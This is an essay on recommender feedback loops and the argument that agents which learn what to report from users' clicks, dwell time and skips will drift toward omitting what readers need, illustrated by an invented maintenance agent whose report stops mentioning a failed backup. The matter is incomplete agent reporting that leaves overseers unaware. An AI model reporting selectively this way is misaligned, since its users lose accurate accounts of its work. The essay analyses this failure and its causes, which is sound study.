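# Recommender feedback loops as evidence about agents that learn what to report

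## Feeds, agent reports and the argument that links them

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for a user by predicting how the user will respond to them. Video sites use one to fill the home page, shops to suggest the next purchase, and social networks to order the posts in a feed. There are usually far more items than anyone could look through, so the system largely determines what a person sees. "Exposure" here means the items that reach the user's screen, whether or not the user reacts to them.

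To predict responses, the system needs a record of earlier ones. Some users rate films or state which subjects they want, but most rarely do. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that adapt to individual users, describes such explicit signals as highly informative but sparse, and notes that designers often infer preferences from behaviour instead. Implicit feedback is behaviour that a system treats as a sign of preference, such as a click, a skip or the time spent on a page (dwell time). It requires no effort from the user and accumulates with every visit. Engagement is the total of such behaviour that designers train a system to increase.

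### The cycle of showing, reacting and retraining

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) model the cycle in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, a theoretical paper from the AI laboratory DeepMind. At time step t the system has an internal model, θₜ, which usually predicts how the user will react to each item. The system uses it to pick a short list, aₜ, from all the available items. The user's feedback, cₜ, is in the simplest case a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each listed item the user clicked and a zero for each the user passed over. An item that was not on the list gets neither. The system then computes a new model, θₜ₊₁, from the old model, the list and the feedback, and uses it to pick the next list.

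The user may change as well. Jiang and colleagues represent the user's interest in each item as a number, μₜ, which is large and positive for something the user likes and negative for something the user dislikes. In their main example, interest in an item rises after a click and falls when the item appears and the user does not click. The next round of clicks then reflects slightly different interests. The cycle is a feedback loop because the system's choices shape the behaviour from which it next learns.

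The model separates two effects that public debate often confuses. A filter bubble, a term Jiang and colleagues take from Eli Pariser's 2011 book, is limited exposure caused by the system's personalized selection. An echo chamber is the strengthening of a user's interest or opinion by repeated exposure to the same kind of content, though their definition also covers interest that repeated exposure weakens. To study the echo chamber alone, they remove selection from the model by having the system serve one fixed item at every step, so only the user's interest can change. Conversely, someone whose tastes never change can still be in a filter bubble, because the system has stopped offering most of what that person would have liked.

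Narrowing is a decline over time in the variety of what one user sees. Homogenization means that different users come to see or choose the same things. Either can happen without the other. For example, a news site that replaced a thousand varied personal selections with one equally varied front page would homogenize what its readers see without narrowing it.

### What an agent report is

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps on a user's behalf. Most agents today run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. In Xu and colleagues' formal description, the agent chooses each action based on the state of its surroundings and the context it has accumulated. An action may be a search, a command, a change to a file or a message to the user.

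Few users want to follow every step, so the agent also writes an agent report, a short, readable account of its work. The software around the agent can also automatically record every action in an execution log, which is long and which the agent does not write.

OpenAI's *Automations*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, describes a working case. A user gives the agent a prompt and a schedule, and the agent runs in the background. Runs with findings appear in an inbox called Triage, and the app automatically archives runs with nothing to report. For jobs that keep returning to one conversation, OpenAI advises users to say in the prompt how the agent should decide whether anything is important enough to report. A sample prompt for a daily briefing on a software project asks for a short narrative on each line of work, without the identifiers of individual code changes. The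 report therefore leaves things out from the first day, but under a rule that the user wrote and can edit. OpenAI does not describe the agent learning from what the user reads, but the inbox has a filter for unread runs, so the app must keep some record of which ones the user has looked at.

In adaptive reporting, the agent chooses what to report from the user's past reactions to reports. The general scheme is already standard in research on personalized agents. Xu and colleagues describe an agent that estimates each user's preferences, chooses its actions partly based on that estimate, and revises it using explicit signals, such as corrections and ratings, and implicit ones, such as behaviour patterns and response timing. Two users who set the same task can therefore get different results. Writing a report is one of the agent's actions, so the scheme applies to reports too.

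To build this, a designer would need a report divided into parts, a screen that records which parts the user opens, expands or dismisses, and a rule that uses those records to score each part. The highest-scoring parts go into the next report. The preference estimate corresponds to θₜ in the recommender model, and the parts of the report correspond to the items.

### ChatGPT Pulse and Gemini's Daily Brief

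Two consumer products have come close to this. Both deliver a morning briefing, which is something between a feed and a report on finished work.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) announced Pulse on 25 September as a preview for Pro subscribers. Each night ChatGPT researched topics drawn from the user's stored memories, past chats and direct feedback. In the morning it delivered the results as visual cards, which the user could scan or open for more detail. Users could give a card a thumbs up or down, request topics through a "curate" button, and view or delete their feedback history. According to OpenAI, Pulse remembered this feedback and was meant to improve as it learned from use.

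It is less clear whether opening a card counted as feedback. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Pulse*, lists memories, curate requests, connected apps, news and trends, and card interactions as signals used to choose topics. The only example it gives of a card interaction is a thumbs up or down. OpenAI did not name opening a card as a signal, so it would be a mistake to assume that it was one, although it could fall under "card interactions" in the ordinary sense of the term.

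Users' responses to cards could also affect later topics through their chat history, a less direct route that is better documented. Pulse drew its topics partly from past chats. A card disappeared after a day unless the user saved it or asked a follow-up question, either of which turned it into a chat. On that description, questioning a card added to the history Pulse used to find new topics, while reading it carefully and closing it may have added nothing. OpenAI also said it aimed to balance personalization with discovery, so that users would see new topics alongside familiar ones.

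Pulse no longer exists. In June 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would retire the product within fourteen days and move daily updates into scheduled tasks. Bonifacic (2026) reported on 17 June, in *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks*, that ChatGPT had gained a new hub for these tasks. A user can still ask for a daily briefing from past chats and emails. OpenAI's help page *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, as it stood in October 2026, covers monitoring tasks that notify the user only when a relevant update occurs, but describes no learning from reactions to earlier notifications. The closest feature it describes is that inactive tasks may pause automatically. In a statement that 9to5Mac quoted, OpenAI applied this to "unattended" tasks after a period of inactivity. The company does not define inactivity. If it means that the user has stopped opening the results, a lack of reactions can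 switch off a whole report, but it may mean something else.

In May 2026, Google introduced Daily Brief, which it called an agent (*The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help*, 2026). Daily Brief gathers urgent messages from the user's Gmail, events from the calendar and details from connected apps, ranks them by the user's goals and suggests next steps. The user steers it with a thumbs up or down, and Google promises on the product page, *Daily Brief*, that feedback will change the very next brief.

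Google's support page lists the reactions that personalize later briefs: chatting about an item, marking it complete, dismissing it, and rating it helpful or not helpful. Dismissal is the closest of these to a skip, though the user has to choose it from a menu. The list does not include opening, reading or ignoring an item. A reviewer for Android Authority complained that the brief kept bringing up emails the reviewer had ignored on purpose. That is what one would expect if ignoring an item has no effect, though one person's experience is weak evidence about how a product works.

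Daily Brief began as a feature for paying subscribers in the United States. In September, *Gemini app makes Daily Brief free in the US* (Li, 2026) reported that Google had dropped the subscription requirement there. *Google finally brings Gemini Daily Brief to free users* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the rollout was gradual and that Google was working on easier ways to customize the brief.

Personalized briefings that learn from deliberate reactions therefore already exist as products. Their designs would also allow learning from what a user merely reads or skips, but neither maker has documented this.

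### A constructed example: the maintenance agent

This running example is invented, including its figures. A small company has an agent that maintains its servers at night by installing updates, running tests, checking that the backup finished and tidying up what it can. Its report has eight possible parts, and for the first thirty mornings the administrator sees all eight as headings that open with a click. The agent records the clicks and, for each part, divides the number of times it was opened by the number of times it appeared. From the thirty-first morning, the agent lists only the four parts with the highest share and leaves the rest in the execution log.

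| Part of the report | Openings in 30 mornings | Share | From morning 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 29 | 0.97 | listed |
| Changes made | 22 | 0.73 | listed |
| Tests | 18 | 0.60 | listed |
| Cost | 9 | 0.30 | listed |
| Work not done | 4 | 0.13 | log only |
| Backup status | 2 | 0.07 | log only |
| Permissions used | 1 | 0.03 | log only |
| Assumptions | 1 | 0.03 | log only |

The administrator rarely opened the backup status because the backup had worked every night. On the forty-seventh night it failed, and the error was in the log. The morning report had four parts, all accurate, but none mentioned backups. The share for backup status stayed at two in thirty because the administrator could not click a heading that did not appear.

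The label "log only" also overstates what the log contains for some of the parts. A log of actions will record the failed backup command, but it may have no entry for a job the agent never started or an assumption it made.

The missing backup heading corresponds to a filter bubble in the recommender literature, because the agent's selection has limited what the administrator sees. If months of reading about tests every morning also led the administrator to care more about tests and less about everything else, that would be an echo chamber. Restoring the heading would end the filter bubble at once, but an administrator who had lost interest in backups might still skip it.

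### The argument in five premises

The argument from feeds to agent reports runs as follows.

1. **The system treats reactions as a measure of worth.** The maintenance agent scores each part by how often the administrator opens it, and uses that score as if it were the part's value to the reader.
2. **It shows less of what draws no reaction.** Parts with low scores lose their place in the report.
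3. **What the system does not show yields no evidence that could restore it.** The backup heading cannot earn a click while it is absent. The exception is exploration, in which a system shows items it does not currently rate highly in order to learn about them.
4. **The reader comes to know less, or to judge worse, without noticing.** The administrator believes the servers are in good order, and nothing in the report gives a reason to doubt it.
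5. **Agent reports resemble feeds in the respects that make the first four premises true.** The parts of a report behave like items in a feed, openings behave like clicks, and the reader depends on the selection in a similar way.

The conclusion is that an agent that learns what to report from its user's reactions will, over time, stop telling the user things they need to know. A scoring rule and an ordinary reader are enough to cause this, even if the agent has no intention of concealing anything.

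The first three premises describe a mechanism that could operate without harming anyone. If a report drops a part that would never have mattered, its reader only saves time. The fourth premise adds the claim of harm. Researchers can test all four on feeds, where hundreds of millions of people have been clicking for years, and on software that hides unused menu items or health dashboard panels, which is a closer case to reports. The fifth premise is that the findings also apply to agent reports. This could be true for some of the four premises and false for others, since an agent might learn what to report in the way a feed learns what to show, yet differ from a feed in how much harm its omissions do.

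## What clicks, dwell time and skips reveal about a reader

Designers treat reactions as a measure of worth, as premise 1 describes, largely because explicit ratings are scarce. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1 to 3% of chatbot users give a thumbs up or down. By contrast, Twitter in April 2023 could rank posts by predicting ten types of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). Treating reactions this way relies on what economists call revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they want.

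### What else can cause each signal

A click shows that the reader noticed a heading and judged from it that the contents might be worth a look. The cause may be interest, but it may also be the heading's place at the top of the list, curiosity about odd wording, or confusion. The administrator of the maintenance agent might open "Changes made" every morning because the summary above it is unclear. A better summary would then reduce the clicks, which the scoring rule would count as a loss of interest.

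Dwell time has a similar problem. Chang and colleagues found that people tend to spend longer on chatbot answers they like and to read further into them. But a reader may also linger over a paragraph that makes no sense, or leave it open while doing something else. Short dwell times are just as ambiguous. If a reader needs to know only that the backup finished at 03:10, the most useful line in the report may take two seconds to read.

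A skip may mean that the reader saw the item and did not want it, never saw it, was in a hurry, or trusted the agent. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with twelve regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its work without checking. One gave less thought to the output when rushing to finish. Another checked the system's work at first and stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Skipping out of trust reflects the agent's past reliability and is weak evidence of whether the skipped part matters, as with the administrator who neglected the backup status.

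Expanding a collapsed item shows that the reader wanted more than the visible line provided. Most readers have no reason to expand a line like "Backup: completed, 212 GB". The better a heading summarizes what lies beneath it, the fewer expansions it will get. Expanding takes deliberate effort, so it looks like the strongest of the four signals, but an agent that ranks parts by expansions will tend to penalize its most informative headings.

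### The examination model

Position is the easiest of these confounds to put into numbers. Researchers on web search have long known that people click the top results more often partly because they look there first. Their standard way of separating looking from wanting is the examination model. Applied to a report, it is:

P(expand) = P(noticed) × P(wanted if noticed)

Suppose a reader notices a part near the bottom of a report on 20% of mornings, and wants it half the times they notice it. Its expansion rate is 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10. The reader notices a part at the top on 90% of mornings but wants it only 20% of the times they notice it, so its expansion rate is 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18. The agent ranks the top part first, although the reader is two and a half times as likely to want the bottom part when they notice it.

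Dividing each expansion rate by the probability of noticing corrects for this and recovers 0.50 and 0.20. But the agent does not observe whether the reader noticed a part. An expansion rate of 0.10 could come from a part that the reader rarely sees but often wants, or from one that the reader always sees but rarely wants. Varying the order of the report helps. If the bottom part moves to the top on some mornings and its rate rises from 0.10 to 0.45, the reader must notice the top position 4.5 times as often as the bottom one, provided the move does not change how much the reader wants the part. With that ratio, the agent can rank the parts fairly without knowing either probability.

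The probability that a reader notices something depends on the layout, so a general rule such as "higher means more noticed" can't replace that experiment. Chang and colleagues used readers' webcams to estimate where they looked in chatbot answers. Early text got the most attention on average. But when two answers appeared side by side, readers focused on the opening words of the right-hand answer and the upper middle of the left-hand one. Redesigning the report would therefore change the probabilities.

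Even a perfect correction for position would not solve the backup problem. P(wanted if noticed) is an average over the thirty mornings on record, and the backup worked on all of them. The administrator needs to know the heading's value on a morning when the backup has failed, and the record contains no information about that.

### Why silence is not a "no"

The same product of two variables appears in research on chatbots. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) set out to train a reward model from behaviour such as clicks, copies and skips. A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers by how much people would like them. Using copying as an example, they write the observed feedback as Y = Y\* × T, where Y\* is 1 if the user likes the answer and T is 1 if the user is disposed to act on that kind of answer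 at all. The user copies the answer only if both are 1.

When Y is 0, the data do not show which factor was missing. Wang and colleagues call this a lack of definite negatives. Copying an answer is a fairly clear sign that the user was satisfied, but a satisfied user may also leave an answer uncopied because they had no use for a copy.

In the examination model, the reader notices the bottom part of the report on 20 of 100 mornings and opens it on 10. The reader would also have wanted it on 40 of the 80 mornings when they didn't notice it. So the reader wanted the bottom part on 40 of the 90 mornings when they didn't open it (44%). For the top part, the figure is 2 of 82, or about 2%. An agent that records every unopened part as unwanted is therefore wrong nearly half the time about the bottom part, but rarely about the top.

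People often copy a factual answer they like, but they rarely copy a reply in casual conversation, however much they enjoyed it, so the absence of a copy means something different in each case. Wang and colleagues call this selection bias. Reports are likely to have it too. An administrator may paste a line from "Changes made" into a ticket, but a list of assumptions contains nothing to paste.

ImplicitRM, the remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, estimates the probability that the user likes each answer and the probability that the user would act on it. It then treats every uncopied answer as partly liked and partly disliked, in proportion to those estimates. They tested it on three existing datasets of explicitly rated answers, simulating the copying and hiding the ratings during training. Treating every uncopied answer as disliked gave an R² (the share of the variation in the true ratings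 that a model predicts) of 0.12, 0.15 and 0.55, while ImplicitRM reached 0.31, 0.52 and 0.79.

Another experiment varied how often a liked answer led to an action. When only 10% did, the gap in R² between the naive method and ImplicitRM on one dataset was about 0.65. At 90%, it was 0.10. Counting reactions therefore works tolerably for users who react to nearly everything they like, but poorly for those who rarely react, as is presumably true of most readers of a morning report.

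These results probably overstate how well the correction works, because the simulated users followed the same product rule that ImplicitRM assumes and never misclicked or copied out of confusion. The proof that the method is unbiased also holds only if its estimates of the hidden probabilities are right, and users' behaviour does not show those probabilities directly.

### Evidence that behaviour does predict preference

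Implicit feedback still has some value, and Chang and colleagues have the best evidence of that here. They paid workers to question chatbots about unfamiliar topics while a website recorded mouse position and estimated gaze direction about ten times a second. The dataset covers 1,336 questions from 59 people. In 695 cases, the worker saw two answers side by side and said which was better.

Reward models given only the question and the two answers predicted the reader's stated preference about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that used selected features of the mouse and gaze records reached 64%. The useful features included the time spent on each answer and the furthest point the reader reached. Mouse data contributed more than gaze data, mainly on long answers, where people had to move the pointer into the text box to scroll.

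The improvement carried over into training. Chang and colleagues used the predicted preferences to adjust eight small language models, and had another language model score the results from 1 to 10. Predictions from text alone raised the average score by 0.12 points over the same models before the adjustment. Predictions that used mouse data without gaze data raised it by 0.35, but those that used both raised it by only 0.19. The researchers suspect that noise in the webcam data reduced the gain, so adding another signal about the reader can make the result worse.

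Scrolling and reading time therefore carry information about what people like, and a report-writing agent could use it. But the experiment removed much of the ambiguity that such an agent would face. The workers had to judge every answer before they could go on, which gave them a reason to look at both and, in the terms of the examination model, pushed the probability of noticing towards one. An administrator reading a report has no such obligation. Even in the experiment, the best model was wrong about more than a third of the comparisons.

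The model was predicting which answers the workers would prefer. The workers knew little about the topics, so they could have preferred the less accurate answer. For a report on finished work, the main worry is that what readers like may differ from what they need.

### Engagement can rise while welfare falls

Inferring preferences from behaviour runs into a deeper problem when people do things that, on reflection, they do not want to do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

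Their model divides the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive: if an item appeals to it, the user moves straight on to the next. System 2 is thoughtful, and Kleinberg and colleagues take its preferences as the user's real ones. It decides whether to visit the platform at all, but can end a visit only when system 1 is not in control. Four quantities matter:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while its interest lasts.
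- W is what the user could have gained by spending that time elsewhere.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item hooks system 1, which they call moreishness.

System 2's interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each of these brings a net gain of v − W. After that, system 1 keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. Adding these up gives the expected session length, E[T], and the expected net benefit to the user, E[S]:

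E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If E[S] would be negative, system 2 keeps the reader off the platform and both quantities are zero. The platform observes the session length but not the benefit. The illustrative figures below, which use v = 1.5 and W = 1, show why this matters.

| Content | q | p | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 items | 2.5 |
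| Holds real interest for longer | 0.86 | 0 | 7 items | 3.5 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.67 | 7 items | 0.5 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.5 items | 0 |

The two middle changes produce the same session length, so a platform that measures only session length would score them equally, even though the user benefits seven times as much from one as from the other. If the platform can vary only moreishness, it will keep raising p because engagement keeps rising. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in this case engagement peaks where the user's net benefit is exactly zero. If the platform raises p any further, the user quits altogether, and the platform sees engagement suddenly collapse after a long rise.

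Moreishness is not always bad, however, because some content is both harder to put down and more valuable. Suppose v starts at 1.5 and rises by 0.8 for every unit of p, with q still at 0.80. The net benefit then climbs from 2.5 to a peak of 3.5 at p = 0.5 and falls back to zero at about p = 0.86, while engagement increases throughout. Engagement is therefore a good guide to net benefit only up to the peak, and the session data do not show where the peak is.

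The platform in the model is designed only to make its users happy, and it fails because it treats their behaviour as their preference. The argument therefore also applies to an agent whose maker has no interest in holding anyone's attention. This failure is less likely with reports, because an eight-part report ends and few people read compulsively about server maintenance. But a designer still needs some evidence besides the behaviour itself to know whether more of it is good.

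### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

Milli and colleagues collected that kind of evidence from 806 Twitter users in the United States, whom they recruited between 11 and 27 February 2023 after publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan. A browser extension captured the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

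People choose whom to follow, so the recent tweets already reflect their deliberate choices. The difference between the two sets of ten shows what the ranking adds. Milli and colleagues report it in standard deviations (SD), which allow comparison between different scales. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 SD small and one of 0.5 SD medium.

Compared with a chronological feed, Twitter's engagement-based ranking selected tweets that expressed more anger (0.47 SD), more partisanship (0.24 SD) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24 SD). Readers felt worse about their opponents after reading them (−0.17 SD). They rated the value of the selected tweets slightly higher overall (0.06 SD), but rated the political ones lower (−0.18 SD). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement-based ranking makes people spend more time on the site.

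This result is mixed evidence for premise 1. The ranked tweets came out ahead overall, so the signals were not misleading across the board. But the gain was tiny for a system built on ten kinds of behavioural prediction, and the ranked political tweets came out behind. Averages can hide this kind of reversal, so a report-writing agent that follows clicks might do slightly better overall and still do worse on one kind of content.

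Milli and colleagues tested ranking tweets by what people say they want, in an exploratory analysis they had not preregistered. From the roughly twenty tweets each person had judged, they kept the ten that the person valued most. This set was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's ranking, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by stated preference may therefore reinforce what people already believe.

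The evidence for that is tentative. There were only about twenty tweets to choose from, and about half had been picked for engagement, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided the extra exposure to the reader's own side. Milli and colleagues also point to earlier research on Facebook in which stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. The audit is also limited because it captured a single moment and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

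People can ask for less of something they need, so stated preferences, like clicks, are imperfect evidence of a reader's needs. After thirty successful backups, an administrator with a list of tick boxes might well have unticked the backup status, with the same result as under the click-counting rule.

### Careful and careless readers of an agent's work

Research on feeds has to rely on what people say they value, because feeds have no right answers. With an agent's work, researchers can check whether the reader caught a mistake. Dissanayake and colleagues did this with 36 people who knew some Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, which wrote code for them to inspect, test and correct. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect that passed the checks but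 broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results. They averaged 10.8 minutes on those tasks and 5.8 on the ones where they missed it. They also spent 62% of the time without typing when they fixed the defect, against 43% when they missed it. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that participants may have used the pauses to read the code and think about the requirements. Some of the extra time must have gone into making the repair, so the difference in time overstates how much longer the successful participants spent looking for the defect. The difference in typing is harder to explain by the repair, since a repair by hand would involve more typing. An agent that treats activity as a sign of attention would have scored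 many of the most careful readers as idle.

The number of checks didn't reveal much either. In 65 of the 71 tasks, people did more than run the compulsory checks. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not expose the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Either check appears in a log as one more run of the program. Among the tasks with silent defects, participants made only generic checks in 23. In 35, they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they did not recognize what it showed.

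Asking participants how confident they were would not have helped to tell missed defects from fixed ones. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where they missed the defect, and they were about as confident when they fixed it. Asking about effort worked somewhat better. Participants rated their thoroughness at 4.14 out of 5 on average for the defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they missed.

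Closer monitoring of the body added little. Cursor speed and distance did not separate successes from failures, heart and breathing measures showed nothing reliable, and the gaze results reversed depending on whether the comparison was between people or within one person. These findings do not contradict the mouse data of Chang and colleagues, who were predicting which answer someone liked. It is apparently harder to tell from movement whether a reader has understood the work well enough to find what is wrong with it.

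The study also hints at how quickly trust returns. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is weak evidence. If it holds up, a reader's attention to the same kind of output can change sharply within an hour, and an average over thirty mornings would mix very different states of mind.

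The defects were artificial and varied greatly in difficulty, with success rates from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Participants were also judging code, which takes more work than reading a report. Still, the pattern is a problem for any agent that learns from approval, because quick, confident acceptance looks like satisfaction, and here it was typical of people who had just accepted faulty work.

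### File names that users read without clicking

Some valuable reading produces no event. Claude Code, Anthropic's terminal-based coding agent, used to list the files it was reading as it worked. *Claude Code hid file-access data* (Sawers, 2026) reports that in early 2026 Anthropic replaced the file names with a line such as "Read 3 files (ctrl+o to expand)".

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained the reasoning behind the new display in February on Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny. The agent could now run for hours or days, and its output had become overwhelming. The team wanted to show what was most relevant and keep the rest available. It had used the new display internally for more than a month. Cherny wrote that most users preferred it but conceded that it had "missed the mark" for some.

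Those users said they had used the old display to check which files the agent was reading. One commenter, a chief technology officer, wanted to see in the first three seconds whether the agent was looking in the right part of a large codebase, where files for unrelated parts of the business can have similar names. If it was, the commenter moved on to another task. Another had often spotted the agent reading the wrong files and interrupted it to supply more context.

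The log records interruptions, but users interrupt only when something is wrong. Otherwise they glance at the file names, are reassured and move on. A system that learned from clicks would have had no evidence that anyone used the names, because they were already on the screen and there was nothing to click. Anthropic does not appear to have relied on such data. Cherny referred to internal use and user feedback, so this was an ordinary design decision, not a case of adaptive reporting. The people who complained on a forum are also not a representative sample, and nobody has published figures on how many users relied on the names.

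Anthropic responded by changing the "verbose" setting to show file paths without the rest of the detail. Its changelog also lists an improvement on 17 February that shows the current file beneath the summary line while the agent is working. Users can again see file names during the work, but the finished line still doesn't list them. An outside developer wrote a patch, *show file in collapsed read*, to put the names back in that line, arguing that a session's history was harder to skim without them.

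The shorter display creates an event to count where there was none before, because anyone who wants the names must now press ctrl+o. Counting those key presses would still underestimate how much the names were worth. Glancing at them took almost no effort, and some people who benefited from doing so many times a day will not stop to press a key each time.

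## How learning from reactions narrows what is shown

An agent that scores the parts of a report by the reader's reactions also needs a rule for using those scores to build the report. The maintenance agent lists the four highest-scoring parts, so it satisfies premise 2 (the system shows less of what draws no reaction) by design. Premise 3, that an omitted part yields no evidence that could restore it, is less obvious. A useful part may score badly by chance over a few mornings, and one might expect its score to recover later.

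### How a useful heading can disappear by chance

Suppose the administrator would expand a certain heading on 30% of the mornings it appears, but the agent tries each heading for only three mornings. The chance that the administrator doesn't expand it on any of them is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, or about one in three.

Suppose also that the agent estimates each heading's expansion rate as (expansions + 1)/(appearances + 2). The added constants keep the estimate from being exactly 0 or 1 after only a few trials. If a heading with a true rate of 0.3 is not expanded on the first three mornings it appears, its estimate is (0 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.2. If four other headings have higher estimates, the agent leaves this one out. While it is left out, it gains neither appearances nor expansions, so its estimate stays at 0.2 and the agent does not list it again as long as four others stay above 0.2.

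Whether a heading's estimate stays above 0.2 depends on its true rate. A heading with a true rate of 0.13 may get into the report because the administrator happened to expand it once in three mornings, which gives it an estimate of 0.4. As the agent keeps showing it, the estimate falls. After 4 expansions in 30 appearances, the estimate is 5/32, or about 0.16, and the agent switches to headings with estimates of 0.2. But if the heading's true rate is 0.25, its estimate will probably settle near 0.25, and the agent may keep showing it indefinitely even when a heading left out of the report has a higher true rate.

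A longer trial helps, but less than one might think. Over thirty mornings, a heading with a true rate of 0.3 has about a 1 in 44,000 chance of never being expanded. But it still has about an 8% chance of ending with an estimate of 0.2 or less, because five or fewer expansions would produce one that low.

Researchers call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who learns what each slot machine pays only by playing it. A greedy algorithm always plays the machine with the best record so far. An exercise in Slivkins's *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) makes the same point about long trials. An unbroken run of failures is the simplest way for a greedy algorithm to abandon an option permanently, but there are others. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) cites proofs that permanent abandonment remains substantially likely even when the algorithm starts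 with many samples of each option.

These errors do not cancel out over time. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that when a system returns more often to options with good records, every option's average record tends to be lower than its true value. An option that starts with bad luck gets fewer trials, so its average stays too low, while an option that starts with good luck gets more trials, which pull its average back down towards its true value.

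In the simplest case, an agent chooses between two headings over three rounds, and each heading has a true rate of 0.30. The agent shows each heading once, then uses the third round for the one with the better record, or for the first if they are tied. On average, both recorded rates end up below the true rate, at 0.27 for the first heading and 0.23 for the second. The proof also covers algorithms that explore, though exploration can make this bias much smaller.

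This can happen even if the agent never drops a heading completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024), a paper on the "hot stove effect" (the persistence of bad first impressions), considers a learner who merely takes fewer samples after a bad start. In one example, an option is worth zero on average, and the learner first observes it twice. If those observations average +1, the learner takes ten more, and the expected overall average falls to 0.17. If they average −1, the learner takes only one more, and the expected overall average is still −0.67. Showing an unpopular heading once a week would therefore leave some of the bias in place.

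Premise 3 has exceptions even without exploration. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows that a greedy algorithm eventually finds the best option if each inferior option's true value is enough by itself to reveal that the option is inferior. Suppose a report has room for one of two headings, whose expansion rates must add up to 1. If the listed heading's rate settles at 0.4, the agent can infer that the missing one would get 0.6, and switch.

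Most problems lack such a link. A greedy algorithm can then get stuck on what Slivkins and colleagues call a decoy, an inferior option that would be the best under some false theory of the rewards. The false theory predicts the decoy's own value correctly, so more data on the decoy cannot refute it. The chance of this may be very small, but it is never zero. Greedy algorithms can also do well when circumstances vary enough between rounds and affect the rewards in a simple way. The maintenance agent doesn't benefit from this, because how often the administrator opens the test results reveals little about how often they would open the backup status.

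### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

The loss of a heading from one person's report is an example of narrowing. People who argue about feeds often confuse narrowing with three other outcomes.

| Outcome | What changes | Example from a music service |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | The variety of what one user is shown | A listener who used to get jazz, folk and techno now gets only jazz |
| Homogenization | The differences between users | A jazz fan and a folk fan now get the same mixed playlist |
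| Concentration | How evenly attention is spread over all the items | A hundred songs now get most of the plays that a thousand used to share |
| Change of interest | What the user likes | After months of jazz, the listener no longer enjoys folk |

Even homogenization and concentration don't always occur together. Suppose a hundred listeners form fifty pairs, and both listeners in a pair play the same ten songs, which no one else plays. Every listener has a perfect match, but each song has two listeners, so no song is more popular than another.

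Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, show that whether recommendations appear to narrow consumption depends heavily on the measure. They place genres on a line and measure both how far apart users' average genres are and how widely each user's choices vary around their own average. Suppose one user consumes items at 2, 4 and 6 on the line, and another at 4, 6 and 8. If recommendations lead both to items at 3, 5 and 7, the difference between the users disappears, but each user's choices vary as widely as before.

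In simulations by Anwar and colleagues, recommendations based on past behaviour led users to converge on popular items, while the variety of what each user consumed barely changed. They define the filter bubble effect as the differences between users divided by the variety within each user's consumption, so by their definition the filter bubble shrank. This does not mean that people consumed a wider range of things.

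### A hundred simulated users

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users whose tastes never changed, so changing interests cannot explain the results. In each round, ten new items arrived and each user picked exactly one item they had not picked before. The choice depended on how much the item appealed to the user and on its position in the list. An item in tenth place needed about six times the appeal of the top item to be chosen over it.

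The researchers compared six ways of ordering the list:

- Popularity put the most chosen items first.
- Content filtering matched labels on the items to the user's tastes.
- Social filtering used the choices of people connected to the user.
- Matrix factorization looked for a small number of hidden taste dimensions in everyone's choices.
- Random ordering ignored the data.
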